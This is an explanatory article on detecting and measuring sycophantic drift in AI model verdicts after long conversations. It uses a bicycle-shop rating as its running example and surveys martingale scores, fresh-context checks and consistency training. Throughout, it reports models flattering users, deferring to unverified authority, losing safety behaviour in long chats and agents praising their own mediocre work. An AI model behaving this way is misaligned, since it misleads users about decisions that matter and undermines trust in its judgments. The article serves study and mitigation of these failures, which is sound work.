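Suppose a judge gives the shop a 40% chance and thinks it equally likely that the owner does or doesn't have a partner's salary to fall back on. The chance would be 60% with the salary and 20% without it. The expected later probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as now. The judge can be sure that learning about the salary will change its estimate, but it shouldn't expect the estimate to rise on average. If it did expect a rise, it should already have raised the estimate.

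If the model's probability rises from 40% to 55% on average across many conversations about different plans, and does so again in the next batch, anyone can predict the rise without reading the conversations. That suggests something other than evidence is causing it.

A sequence of estimates with no predictable direction is called a *martingale*. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies this idea to a series of answers that a model generates on its own. No outside information arrives during the series, so the estimate should stay stable on average. The assistant's compliment at turn 22 is a similar case.

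He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the rule to test how models reason. Six models from that period worked through forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

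Here $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier probability, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is the error. The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero for a rational judge. A positive slope is a sign of *entrenchment*, meaning that high estimates tend to rise compared with low ones.

When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, the gap between two estimates that start 50 points apart widens by an average of 5 points at each step. Strangely, all three exceptions came from a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief.

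In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions. At a score of 0.04, the accuracy given by the fitted line was already worse than that of always answering 50%. He et al. did not find the same link for paper acceptance decisions, possibly because those decisions are themselves a noisy standard.

The Martingale Score would miss flattery that raises every estimate by the same amount, however. If conversations raise a 20% estimate to 35%, a 40% one to 55% and a 60% one to 75%, the slope is zero and all of the rise is in $\beta_0$, which should also be zero. For the shop, the average change matters more than the slope. The study tested a model's own reasoning and debates between copies of a model, rather than friendly conversations with users.

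Measurement noise distorts the slope as well. If a fresh estimate happens to come out too high, the next one will probably be lower, so even a rational judge appears to overreact. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that the slope for such a judge tends toward

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\operatorname{Var}(b)$ that of the true estimates. If the true estimates vary between plans with a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 5, the slope is −0.20. Averaging 20 runs per plan reduces this to about −0.01.

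Akke and colleagues correct the bias by using an earlier estimate, because its noise is independent of the noise in the change. Similarly, the experimenter could take two sets of fresh ratings, measure the change from one set and use the other as the starting point. The average rise needs no correction, because noise that averages to zero doesn't bias it. If the noise in He and colleagues' estimates was independent from step to step, it pushed their scores down and can't explain the positive ones.

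Even after the correction, Akke and colleagues found that five models choosing experiments in chemistry and biology overreacted to each new batch of results, which is the opposite of entrenchment. The experimenter therefore can't assume which way a conversation will shift a model's judgment, and has to measure it in the setting where the model will give its verdicts.

### Other reasons for a predictable rise

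A rise can be predictable even without flattery, because the rule covers every way a conversation could have gone, and an experimenter may have collected only some of them.

Suppose, as in the example above, that half of the owners have the salary and half don't. Those without it hear that their chances have fallen to 20%, get discouraged and leave at turn 10. Every plan still under discussion at turn 40 is then rated at 60%, a rise of 20 points, even though the judge made no mistake. The experimenter should choose which conversations to sample at the first message and include the last estimate from each one that was abandoned.

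Users also choose what to disclose. If owners with a partner's salary mention it and the others say nothing, a careful judge should eventually take the silence as a bad sign and lower its estimate to 20%. A judge that ignores the silence stays at 40% for those owners, so its average rises from 40% to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. This rise is unjustified, even though every stated fact is true and there was no flattery. Giving a fresh context the same information wouldn't detect the problem, because the facts would be just as one-sided. The fresh arm could also include direct questions about debts, savings and competitors, with the owner's answers.

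A rating out of 10 isn't a probability either, but the rule would still apply if the rating were the model's best guess at some fixed quantity, such as the average score ten shopkeepers would give the plan. During the conversation, however, an 8 may come to mean "good for a first attempt". The rule also doesn't hold for log-odds, the scale used in *BASIL* and the Pander Score. In the example with 60% and 20%, the judge's log-odds start at −0.41 and average −0.49 afterward, even though the judge is perfectly rational. The experimenter should therefore ask for the probability of a definite event and average the probabilities themselves.

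Finally, the first verdict may be less accurate than later ones. A model that is too harsh on one-page plans will tend to become more generous as it learns more about them. Atwell and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model underreacts to evidence and the user's opinion happens to push it closer to the consistent answer. They call this being right for the wrong reason. A predictable rise means that the earlier verdict, the later one or the sample is flawed, but only an outcome or a label can show which verdict was more accurate.

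### Values, credentials and kinder wording

When the user asks for advice, their preferences are a legitimate input along with facts about the shop. Suppose the user would value a surviving shop at 9 out of 10, a failed one at 2 and their present job at 6. With a 40% chance of survival, opening the shop is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, so the user should stay. If the user then says that working under the manager is miserable and the job is worth only 4, the advice should change to opening the shop, even though its chance of survival is still 40%.

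The user's stated values therefore belong in the matched fresh context when the question is "Should I do this?", but they shouldn't affect the answer to "Will the shop survive?" A scoring guide in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives top marks only if the user's preference had no substantive effect on the model's evaluation. That standard suits the question about survival, but it would penalize good answers to "Should I do this?" Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem in SycoDrift by labeling claims based on values or faith separately, so the grader doesn't have to treat them as true or false.

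A conversation can also change what the user values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that assistants can influence people's values through repeated use. If the user began to care about independence only after the assistant had praised it for twenty turns, the new value came partly from the conversation. The experimenter can run one fresh arm with the values the user stated at the start and another with those stated at the end. If the advice differs, the user should know that it depends on which values they hold.

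A credential the model can't verify is harder to handle. Suppose the user claims at turn 30 to have managed a shop for ten years. The model would give the plan a 55% chance of success if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. If it thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true, it should answer about 50%. Answering 55% would treat the claim as proven. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight claimed expertise deserves, since that depends on the stakes and on the system's intended role.

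Models can give credentials far too much weight. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), answers shifted more as the endorser's stated expertise increased, whether the endorsement was right or wrong. One small model became more confident in a wrong medical answer when a board-certified physician supposedly backed it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared the claim "I'm a domain expert" with an attribution to a "verified source", both backing the same wrong answer. The attribution had the larger effect in most of the eight models, and in seven of the eight it overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers. The word "verified" had this effect although nothing had been verified, so the list of facts for the shop should say "the owner reports ten years of experience" and avoid words like "confirmed".

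Kinder wording is fine if the substance stays the same. The assistant might give the same warning as "The rent is too high" in a new chat and "I can see how much this means to you, and the rent worries me" in the old one. To check the substance, someone who doesn't know which chat each reply came from can list each reply's verdict, the risks it mentions and its advice. If the friendly reply leaves out the rent, or describes it only as "something to keep an eye on", the evaluation has changed even if the rating hasn't.

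Tone and substance can also change separately. According to *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models that knew more about a user became more emotionally accommodating, but their judgment became more independent in roles that called for criticism and more compliant in supportive ones.

Replies with the same substance may affect the user differently. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) kept an assistant's recommendation and evidence constant but varied its style and how much it tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances. Tailored arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable change in how they rated the assistant. A shop owner could therefore get the same verdict in both chats but be much more likely to act on it in the one where the assistant knows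 about the manager.

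## Setting up a fresh-context check, step by step

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the 8 can run a *fresh-context check*, which means getting a second verdict in a fresh context and comparing it with the one from the conversation. This is much simpler than using a whole set of control histories. A user can do it by hand in a few minutes, a developer can have software run it on selected conversations, and an auditor can run it on stored transcripts.

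*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a similar routine for reviewing code, documents and presentation scripts. The user produces the work with a model in one session, exports only the finished text, has a new session review it, and uses the findings to improve the work. Checking a verdict takes more care, because any accidental difference between the two sessions can be mistaken for an effect of the conversation.

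### Choosing which verdicts to check

Checking every verdict would take a lot of work and produce many false alarms. A fresh-context check is most useful for verdicts on which a lot depends, especially after a long conversation or strong praise from the assistant. The rating of the bicycle shop followed both, and the user may quit a job because of it, so it is worth checking. Little depends on an opinion about a pun for the shop's name, so that can go unchecked.

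People are more likely to question bad news. If a user accepts every 8 but opens a new chat to recheck every 4, the checks may raise some low ratings but will miss any inflated high ones. This pattern is easy to see in a log of past checks, because nearly all the original ratings will be low. A developer can avoid the problem with a fixed rule, such as checking every rating of a financial plan after turn 20.

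Some messages should never be judged without their history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. In rare, high-risk cases, ChatGPT therefore carries short factual notes about those signs into later chats. If the shop's owner has said that life won't be worth living if the plan fails, responding to that statement matters more than getting the rating right.

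### Preparing the brief

The user should paste the proposal into the new chat word for word, because in a summary from the old chat, the owner's "I think about 30 people a week would come in" might become "strong local demand". Signs of this are confident phrases that the owner never wrote and missing numbers. To measure the effect, the user can have the proposal and the summary rated in separate new chats. If the proposal averages 5 and the summary 7, the summary reflects the old conversation's enthusiasm. If there is no written proposal, the user can copy their own messages about the idea, without the assistant's replies.

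The brief also needs a neutral list of relevant facts that the page leaves out, as in the information-matched comparison. Without them, the second verdict may be too harsh. Suppose the page proposes opening with only twenty bicycles, and the owner explained at turn 15 that this is deliberate because the lease can end after six months. A model without this fact may criticize the plan for being too small. An objection that the conversation has already answered is a sign that a fact is missing. The user should then add the fact and run the check again, but should look just as hard for missing unfavorable facts, because otherwise every correction to the list will push the rating up.

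In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tested whether their lists of facts were complete. They split math problems into short pieces, gave a model all the pieces as bullet points in one message, and kept a split only if the model did as well with the bullets as with the original problem. A business plan has no correct rating to check against, but one can ask factual questions such as "Can the lease end early?" with the list in context and again with the full transcript. Different answers suggest that the list is missing something.

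A model can draft the list, but a person should compare it with the transcript. OpenAI uses a specially trained model to write notes about distress, and those notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

### Removing authorship, earlier verdicts and memory

The brief for the new chat should omit who wrote the plan and how the old chat rated it. "A person is considering this plan" is enough. Either "You gave this an 8 yesterday" or "Another AI gave this an 8" could anchor the new rating near 8, and calling it a rival's plan might invite criticism. If the fresh ratings cluster around the old one, the brief may still contain a leftover number or compliment, so it's worth checking.

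If the fresh chat doesn't mention that the user wrote the plan, the gap between the verdicts includes any leniency the model shows the user for having written it. That is appropriate for someone deciding whether to trust the 8. An experimenter who wants to measure only the effect of the forty turns should keep "I wrote this" in both chats.

Memory and user profiles should be off. *System Prompts*, Anthropic's published instructions for Claude's apps, listed separate settings in April 2026 for searching past chats and for generating memory from them. Users could also save preferences about tone and choose a writing style. If a reply in a new chat mentions the manager or the puns, the chat has access to stored information. A reply that mentions neither is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because notes can affect a rating without appearing in the text.

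Both verdicts should also come from the same product. According to the same page, updates to these instructions do not apply to requests that developers send to Claude directly. The apps' instructions tell Claude to avoid confident recommendations on financial questions, which could easily affect how it rates a business plan.

### Asking the same question several times

For the bicycle shop, the whole brief might read:

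> A person is considering the plan below.
>
> [The one-page plan, word for word]
>
> The plan leaves out these facts:
>
> - The owner reports that a partner's salary covers the household bills.
> - The lease can end after six months.
> - Another bicycle shop opened two streets away last year.
>
> What would you rate this plan out of 10?

The last line should repeat the question from the old chat exactly. Changing it to "Find the flaws in this plan" would ask for criticism whether or not the plan has serious problems. To check whether the wording caused a harsh verdict, the user can try the same wording on a plan that experienced shopkeepers consider excellent. If the reply is just as harsh, the wording is producing the criticism.

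Song's review prompt is more balanced. It has the model check whether the facts are right, whether the text contradicts itself, would work in its intended setting, or could be misunderstood, and whether anything important is missing. Even so, about two thirds of the findings from fresh sessions in Song's test matched none of the errors Song had planted, so the user should verify objections before acting on them. Excessive negativity can also come from the model itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, lists "wet blanket" responses as a separate issue from sycophancy.

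Some questions may not get a verdict. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should respond to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by helping the user think it through instead of giving an answer. It might treat "Should I quit my job?" similarly. A rating, or the probability that the shop will still be open in two years, is easier to compare.

The user should decide in advance how many new chats to open and keep every result. If 10% of fresh ratings are 7 or higher, someone who keeps opening new chats until such a rating appears has a 65% chance of getting one within ten tries ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). The records of someone who does this will have a varying number of runs, with the highest rating last. Five new chats, with one request in each, is reasonable for a user working by hand.

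### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from how much the ratings vary when nothing has changed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, $n_c$ the number of ratings from the conversation and $n_f$ the number from fresh contexts, then

$$\text{threshold} = z \cdot s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_c} + \frac{1}{n_f}}$$

The value of $z$ sets the rate of false alarms. With $z = 1.28$ and roughly normal ratings, 10% of verdicts that the conversation hasn't shifted will exceed the threshold by chance. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the threshold is 1.4 points for a user who has one rating from the old chat and five fresh ones, and 0.64 points for a developer who collects eight ratings on copies of the conversation and eight fresh ones.

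This formula looks only for inflated verdicts. After a gloomy conversation, the user would also want to know whether the rating is too low.

A threshold taken from another model or another kind of proposal can be badly wrong. In Kaplan's null test, where both sets of ratings are fresh, the threshold doesn't fit if far more or far fewer than 10% of plans exceed it. If a high score prompted the check, the check also needs new ratings from the old chat. A user who can't copy the conversation to get them should treat a gap only slightly above 1.4 as weak evidence.

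### How many flags are real

A flag doesn't mean that a verdict is probably inflated. Take 1,000 verdicts, of which conversations have unjustifiably shifted 100. Suppose the check catches 70% of the shifted verdicts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It then flags 70 shifted verdicts and 90 sound ones, so only 70 of the 160 flags, or 44%, are real. These are invented figures, but the formula works for any others. If $\pi$ is the share of shifted verdicts, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

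$$P(\text{shifted} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The 840 unflagged verdicts include the 30 shifted verdicts that the check missed, so a verdict that passes still has a 3.6% chance of being shifted, down from 10% before the check.

The check's flags are more reliable when it is used on verdicts that are likely to have shifted. If 30% of long, high-stakes, flattering conversations produce a shifted verdict, about 75% of the check's flags on those conversations will be correct. If only 1% of all conversations do, and the same check is used on all of them, about 7% of its flags will be correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same problem in detecting rare mental health emergencies. When a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

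A stricter threshold or more ratings can also help. The rates of 70% and 10% apply to a check with eight ratings per context, a threshold of 0.64 and unjustified shifts of 0.9 points. The table shows the effect of changing the settings.

| Ratings per context | Threshold | Flagged | Real | Share of flags that are real | Ratings for 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 295 | 60 | 20% | 4,000 |
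| 8 | 0.64 | 160 | 70 | 44% | 16,000 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 63 | 42 | 67% | 16,000 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 90 | 85 | 95% | 64,000 |

The stricter threshold requires no extra ratings, but it misses 58 of the 100 shifted verdicts instead of 30. Taking 32 ratings, four times as many, improves both results.

You can use fewer ratings by starting with eight per context and collecting 32 new ones only for the 160 flagged verdicts, for a total of about 26,000. About 59 of the shifted verdicts and hardly any sound ones exceed the threshold both times. The second round has to use only new ratings because some verdicts were flagged by chance.

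More ratings do not correct a bad brief. The table assumes that the 900 sound verdicts would get the same average rating in both contexts. If the list instead omits a fact worth 0.8 points, the check wrongly flags a sound verdict 63% of the time with eight ratings and 74% with 32. The rate rises because, with more ratings, the check measures the effect of the missing fact more precisely.

### Recording both verdicts

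The record should include the old and new ratings, the brief, the exact question, the model version, the date and the settings. It should also include checks that found nothing. A developer who keeps only the flagged cases can count the false flags but not the shifted verdicts that the check missed.

To estimate how many shifted judgments the check misses, someone can examine a random sample of unflagged cases more thoroughly. At the rates above, about 2 in 50 would be shifted. If nearly every flag is false, the threshold may be too low, or the briefs may keep leaving out the same kind of fact.

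### When the verdicts disagree

Suppose five new chats rate the bicycle shop 5.4 on average. The gap of 2.6 from the original 8 is well above the threshold of 1.4. It is better to show the user both verdicts with their reasons than to average them to 6.7, because if the 8 is inflated, the average keeps half of the inflation. The user also learns much more from the reasons than from a 6.7. For example, the old chat may have stressed the partner's salary while the new ones stressed the rent.

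Next, the user can give a third chat the brief and the two replies, side by side and without labels, and ask which fact explains the gap. They can then repeat the comparison with the replies in reverse order. If the user instead pastes the 5.4 into the old chat, the assistant may give in. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that a rebuttal sways models more when it comes as a follow-up in conversation than when a model evaluates both sides at once.

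Any fact from this comparison needs testing, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the original rating. Suppose the third chat points to a repair contract with a local school, which the owner mentioned at turn 27. The user can add the contract to the brief and ask for five more ratings. If the average rises to 7.5, the list was incomplete and the contract explains most of the gap. If it stays at 5.4, or the only explanation is the owner's "passion", the gap remains unexplained.

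In that case, it makes sense to continue in a new chat, starting from the clean brief. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that follow-up messages in real conversations often contain enough information for a model to answer from scratch. In multi-turn math problems, removing the assistant's earlier replies partly restored the model's performance. A restart also loses useful work, so the user should carry over any calculations they have checked.

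A person should review some disagreements, particularly when the stakes are high and no fact explains the gap between the ratings, or when the answer depends on something the model can't observe, such as how many people walk past the shop. The reviewer should read the brief and reach a judgment before seeing either rating. For a company, reviewers' time may be the main cost of the check. At 15 minutes each, 160 flagged cases take 40 hours and 63 take about 16.

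### Reminders and tests for long conversations

Developers have also taken steps, though most of the published ones concern safety in sensitive conversations, not ratings of business plans. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its programming tool, that performance declines as the context fills up.

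ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which gives the user time to think but doesn't change the transcript. According to Claude's published instructions, Anthropic may add a reminder to the end of the user's message in long conversations to help Claude remember its instructions. That text could be another difference between the old chat and a new one.

OpenAI also built a test set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

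In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic describes a test, which it calls *prefilling*, in which a model continues a real conversation that an older model began. The model reads the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. In the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, the low rates are another reason to start a new chat instead of asking the model to reconsider in the old one.

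Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasized pushback, which users sometimes found excessive. These models are no longer current, and Anthropic found less sycophancy when it ran a similar test on Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a larger version of the same approach. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a new one. It used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often 20 kinds of undesirable behavior would occur after release. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how the new model would have handled the earlier turns.

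Outside auditors usually can't get private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. An auditor could select WildChat conversations that end with a request for an evaluation, have a current model answer them, and run a fresh-context check on each answer.

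### Training toward the fresh answer

*Consistency training* tries to fix the problem in the model's weights. A developer writes pairs of prompts that are identical except for a *cue*, such as the user saying "I like answer A" before a multiple-choice question. The model first answers the clean prompt, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer when the cue is present. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use a loss of this form:

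$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{cue}}, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $y$ is the answer that the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, gave to the clean prompt. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make each token $y_t$ of that answer more likely after the prompt with the cue. People don't need to supply correct answers, because the training target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt.

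With this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the user's wrong suggestion 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Gemma 3 27B improved from 67.8% to 79.5%. A second version, which trains the model's internal activations to match instead of its words, reached 86.7% for Gemini and 80.1% for Gemma. These results come from short multiple-choice questions and don't show what would happen after forty friendly turns.

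Irpan and colleagues point out that the method assumes the clean answer is good. If a model would give the bicycle shop a 9 in a fresh context, training would teach it to give a 9 in every context.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training, including both versions above, on models deliberately given bad habits using other researchers' recipes. In models that tended to confirm a user's wrong answers to math problems, each kind made sycophancy worse more often than better. Only 12% to 42% of the runs improved, depending on the method.

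Training can also teach a model to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four methods and found that hints naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints naming a wrong one. The training made the models discount hints in general without teaching them which ones were right. The hints contained no evidence, so ignoring even a correct one is reasonable, and the result doesn't show that the models would ignore a fact like the partner's salary.

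The hint's position also mattered. The training data placed every hint before the question, and when the hint came at the very end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. A user who adds "please don't tell me it's a bad idea" after the shop plan puts the pressure where those two methods helped least.

Chen and colleagues train the model to match its own answer to a single message containing all the same facts, so new information from the conversation still counts. On grade-school math problems, five models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy when the facts arrived over several turns. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* also uses single-message answers to guide training, and its gains on math carried over to other tasks. For the bicycle shop, the equivalent target would be the model's rating of a full brief that includes the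 salary, the lease and the competitor.

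## How well fresh-context review works

A fresh-context check makes the most sense if a model judges better without the earlier conversation. Few researchers have tested this directly. The main tests, by Song, measure how well a model finds errors in a piece of work, which is only part of judging whether a plan is good.

### Finding planted errors

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a program count Saturday as a business day. Claude then reviewed every piece three times in each of four ways: in a fresh session, in the session that had produced it, a second time in that session, and in a fresh session that also contained the original request.

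The main score, *F1*, combines two others. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a reviewer reports four problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, precision is 50%, recall is 40%, and F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by listing every conceivable problem, because precision would be low.

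| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in the fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the old session. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 26% of the time (p = 0.26), so the test doesn't show that starting a new chat helps.

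These numbers come from a revised version of the paper. The first version was much more favorable to fresh sessions. While reusing the records, Song discovered that in one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and therefore excluded the run, which had a low F1 of 19.4%. With that run included, the fresh sessions' advantage would be statistically significant (p = 0.043). The first version also based its tests on the first run alone, in which the fresh sessions scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

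The fresh session's lead over the *second* same-session review is larger and less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Song reasonably concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session. But according to the prompts in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the second same-session review was supposed to focus on parts that the first had not pointed out. A reviewer that follows this instruction will repeat fewer of the errors it has already found, so its score will fall even if the conversation history has no effect on its judgment.

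It is fairer to compare how many errors each pair of reviews found together. Two fresh reviews matched 64 of the 150 errors, and the two same-session reviews matched 53. The fresh sessions still did better, though their total includes an unusually good first run.

The reviews also differed in language. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the work itself, but Claude wrote many of the fresh ones in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would help the fresh sessions. But the program that matched findings to planted errors compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct findings in English. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

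All of this evidence concerns errors at a specific place in the text. A test like Song's gives some idea of whether a model in a fresh session would notice if the bicycle shop's plan added up the rent wrongly. It doesn't show whether the plan deserves a 5 or an 8, because that depends on how much weight each strength and weakness should get.

### More rounds of review

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used the same 30 pieces to test whether a second review would find errors that the first had missed. In one condition, the reviewer asked questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer read the exchange and reviewed the work again. In another, the second reviewer saw only the work. For both conditions, Song pooled the findings from the two rounds.

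| Condition | Planted errors found per piece | False alarms per piece | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.6 | 5.2 | 53% | 37.6% |
| Second round after questions and answers | 3.0 | 8.5 | 61% | 30.3% |
| Second round with the work only | 3.1 | 9.7 | 62% | 26.3% |

(The scores are higher than in the earlier study because Song improved the matching program.)

The round of questions and answers increased false alarms by 62% and recall by about 8 points. Song later summarized this study as showing no improvement in recall, which contradicts these results.

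F1 somewhat overstates the harm, because Song counted repeated findings against precision, and pooling two reviews produces repeats. Without the repeats, precision still falls from about 34% for one review to 26% and 24% for the two-round conditions. Any real error that Song hadn't planted also counts as a false alarm in all of these studies.

Song suggests that a reviewer who has to find something new starts to invent problems once the easy errors are gone. Some reviewers also started criticizing the author's answers instead of the work. Something similar could happen if the shop's owner answers every objection in the new chat and asks for more. The objections may get weaker, and the chat soon stops being fresh.

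Running three separate fresh reviews and keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of them gave an F1 of 39.3%, the best result in the study. That is only 1.7 points better than a single review, and it takes three times as many reviews. Still, someone who has already opened five new chats about the shop can apply the same idea by taking an objection more seriously if it appears in several of them.

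### Review by a different model

A new chat with the same model uses the same weights, so it may well miss the same things. Song therefore had three models from other developers review Claude's 30 pieces. Given only the work, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Chance could explain all three differences from Claude, and a weak reviewer isn't useful just because it is a different model.

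One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 57%, a difference that isn't significant.

How far did the two models find the same errors? Claude matched 56 of them and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common. The *Jaccard similarity* divides the number found by both by the number found by either:

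$$J = \frac{35}{56 + 64 - 35} = \frac{35}{85} \approx 41\%$$

Across all pairs of runs, the errors found by Claude and GPT-5.4 had an average similarity of 46%, compared with 52% for two fresh Claude sessions, so the second model found only somewhat different errors.

If the two models' findings were independent, they would share about $56 \times 64 / 150 \approx 24$ errors and both miss about 54. In fact they shared 35 and both missed 65, so each model was more likely to miss an error if the other had missed it. Similar training is a possible reason, but some errors are probably hard for any reviewer, and the matching program may have failed to credit both models for the same correct finding.

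Song also cites a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues that compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the models one would most want as a second judge are also the most likely to share a mistake.

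Which model did better also depended on the kind of work. With identical prompts, Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) but a lower one on the tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%). This is weak grounds for choosing GPT-5.4 to judge the bicycle shop's business plan, even though a business plan looks more like a tutorial than like code.

A different model can raise false alarms of its own. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the false alarms from the other developers' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. The most common was a claim that a real tool or feature didn't exist. A second model could wrongly flag a small-business grant in the shop's plan as nonexistent because the grant is newer than the model's training data.

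Some evidence also suggests that mixing models adds little. Song reanalyzed public results from another error-finding test, which used models from early 2024, and found that a mixed pair caught only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the same model. The true difference could be zero. This is weak evidence against mixing because the models were older and the task was different, but the 56.7% is also a single result from one set of Korean software documents.

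### Separate evaluators in agent systems

Agent developers have also tried separating the work from the judging. In an engineering account of agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem is worst for matters of taste, such as web page design, which software tests can't settle. Self-attribution bias would produce this pattern. To counter the self-praise, Anthropic's engineer had one agent build the application and another evaluate it.

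Separation alone did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it identified real problems but judged them minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. According to the account, making a separate evaluator skeptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

In one comparison, a single agent and a full system each built a program for making simple video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the full system's game was playable but cost more than 20 times as much to produce. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the full system also had a planning agent that wrote a far more ambitious specification.

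The evaluator stopped being worth its cost for some tasks when Anthropic switched from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because the newer model could do them reliably alone. On harder tasks, the evaluator still found real gaps, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off but captured no sound.

The evaluator in that last example could also click through the running program, so it had evidence that did not depend on anyone's description of the work. A reviewer judging a plan, such as one for a bicycle shop that hasn't opened, lacks that advantage. The nearest equivalent is to have the reviewer check whatever can be checked, like whether the expected sales would cover the rent.

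Adjusting the evaluator until it agrees with a person also makes it only as good as that person's judgment. The engineer at least had working and broken programs to compare, but a shop owner who keeps rewriting the brief until the rating "seems fair" will mostly get their own opinion back.

### The Allan Brooks case

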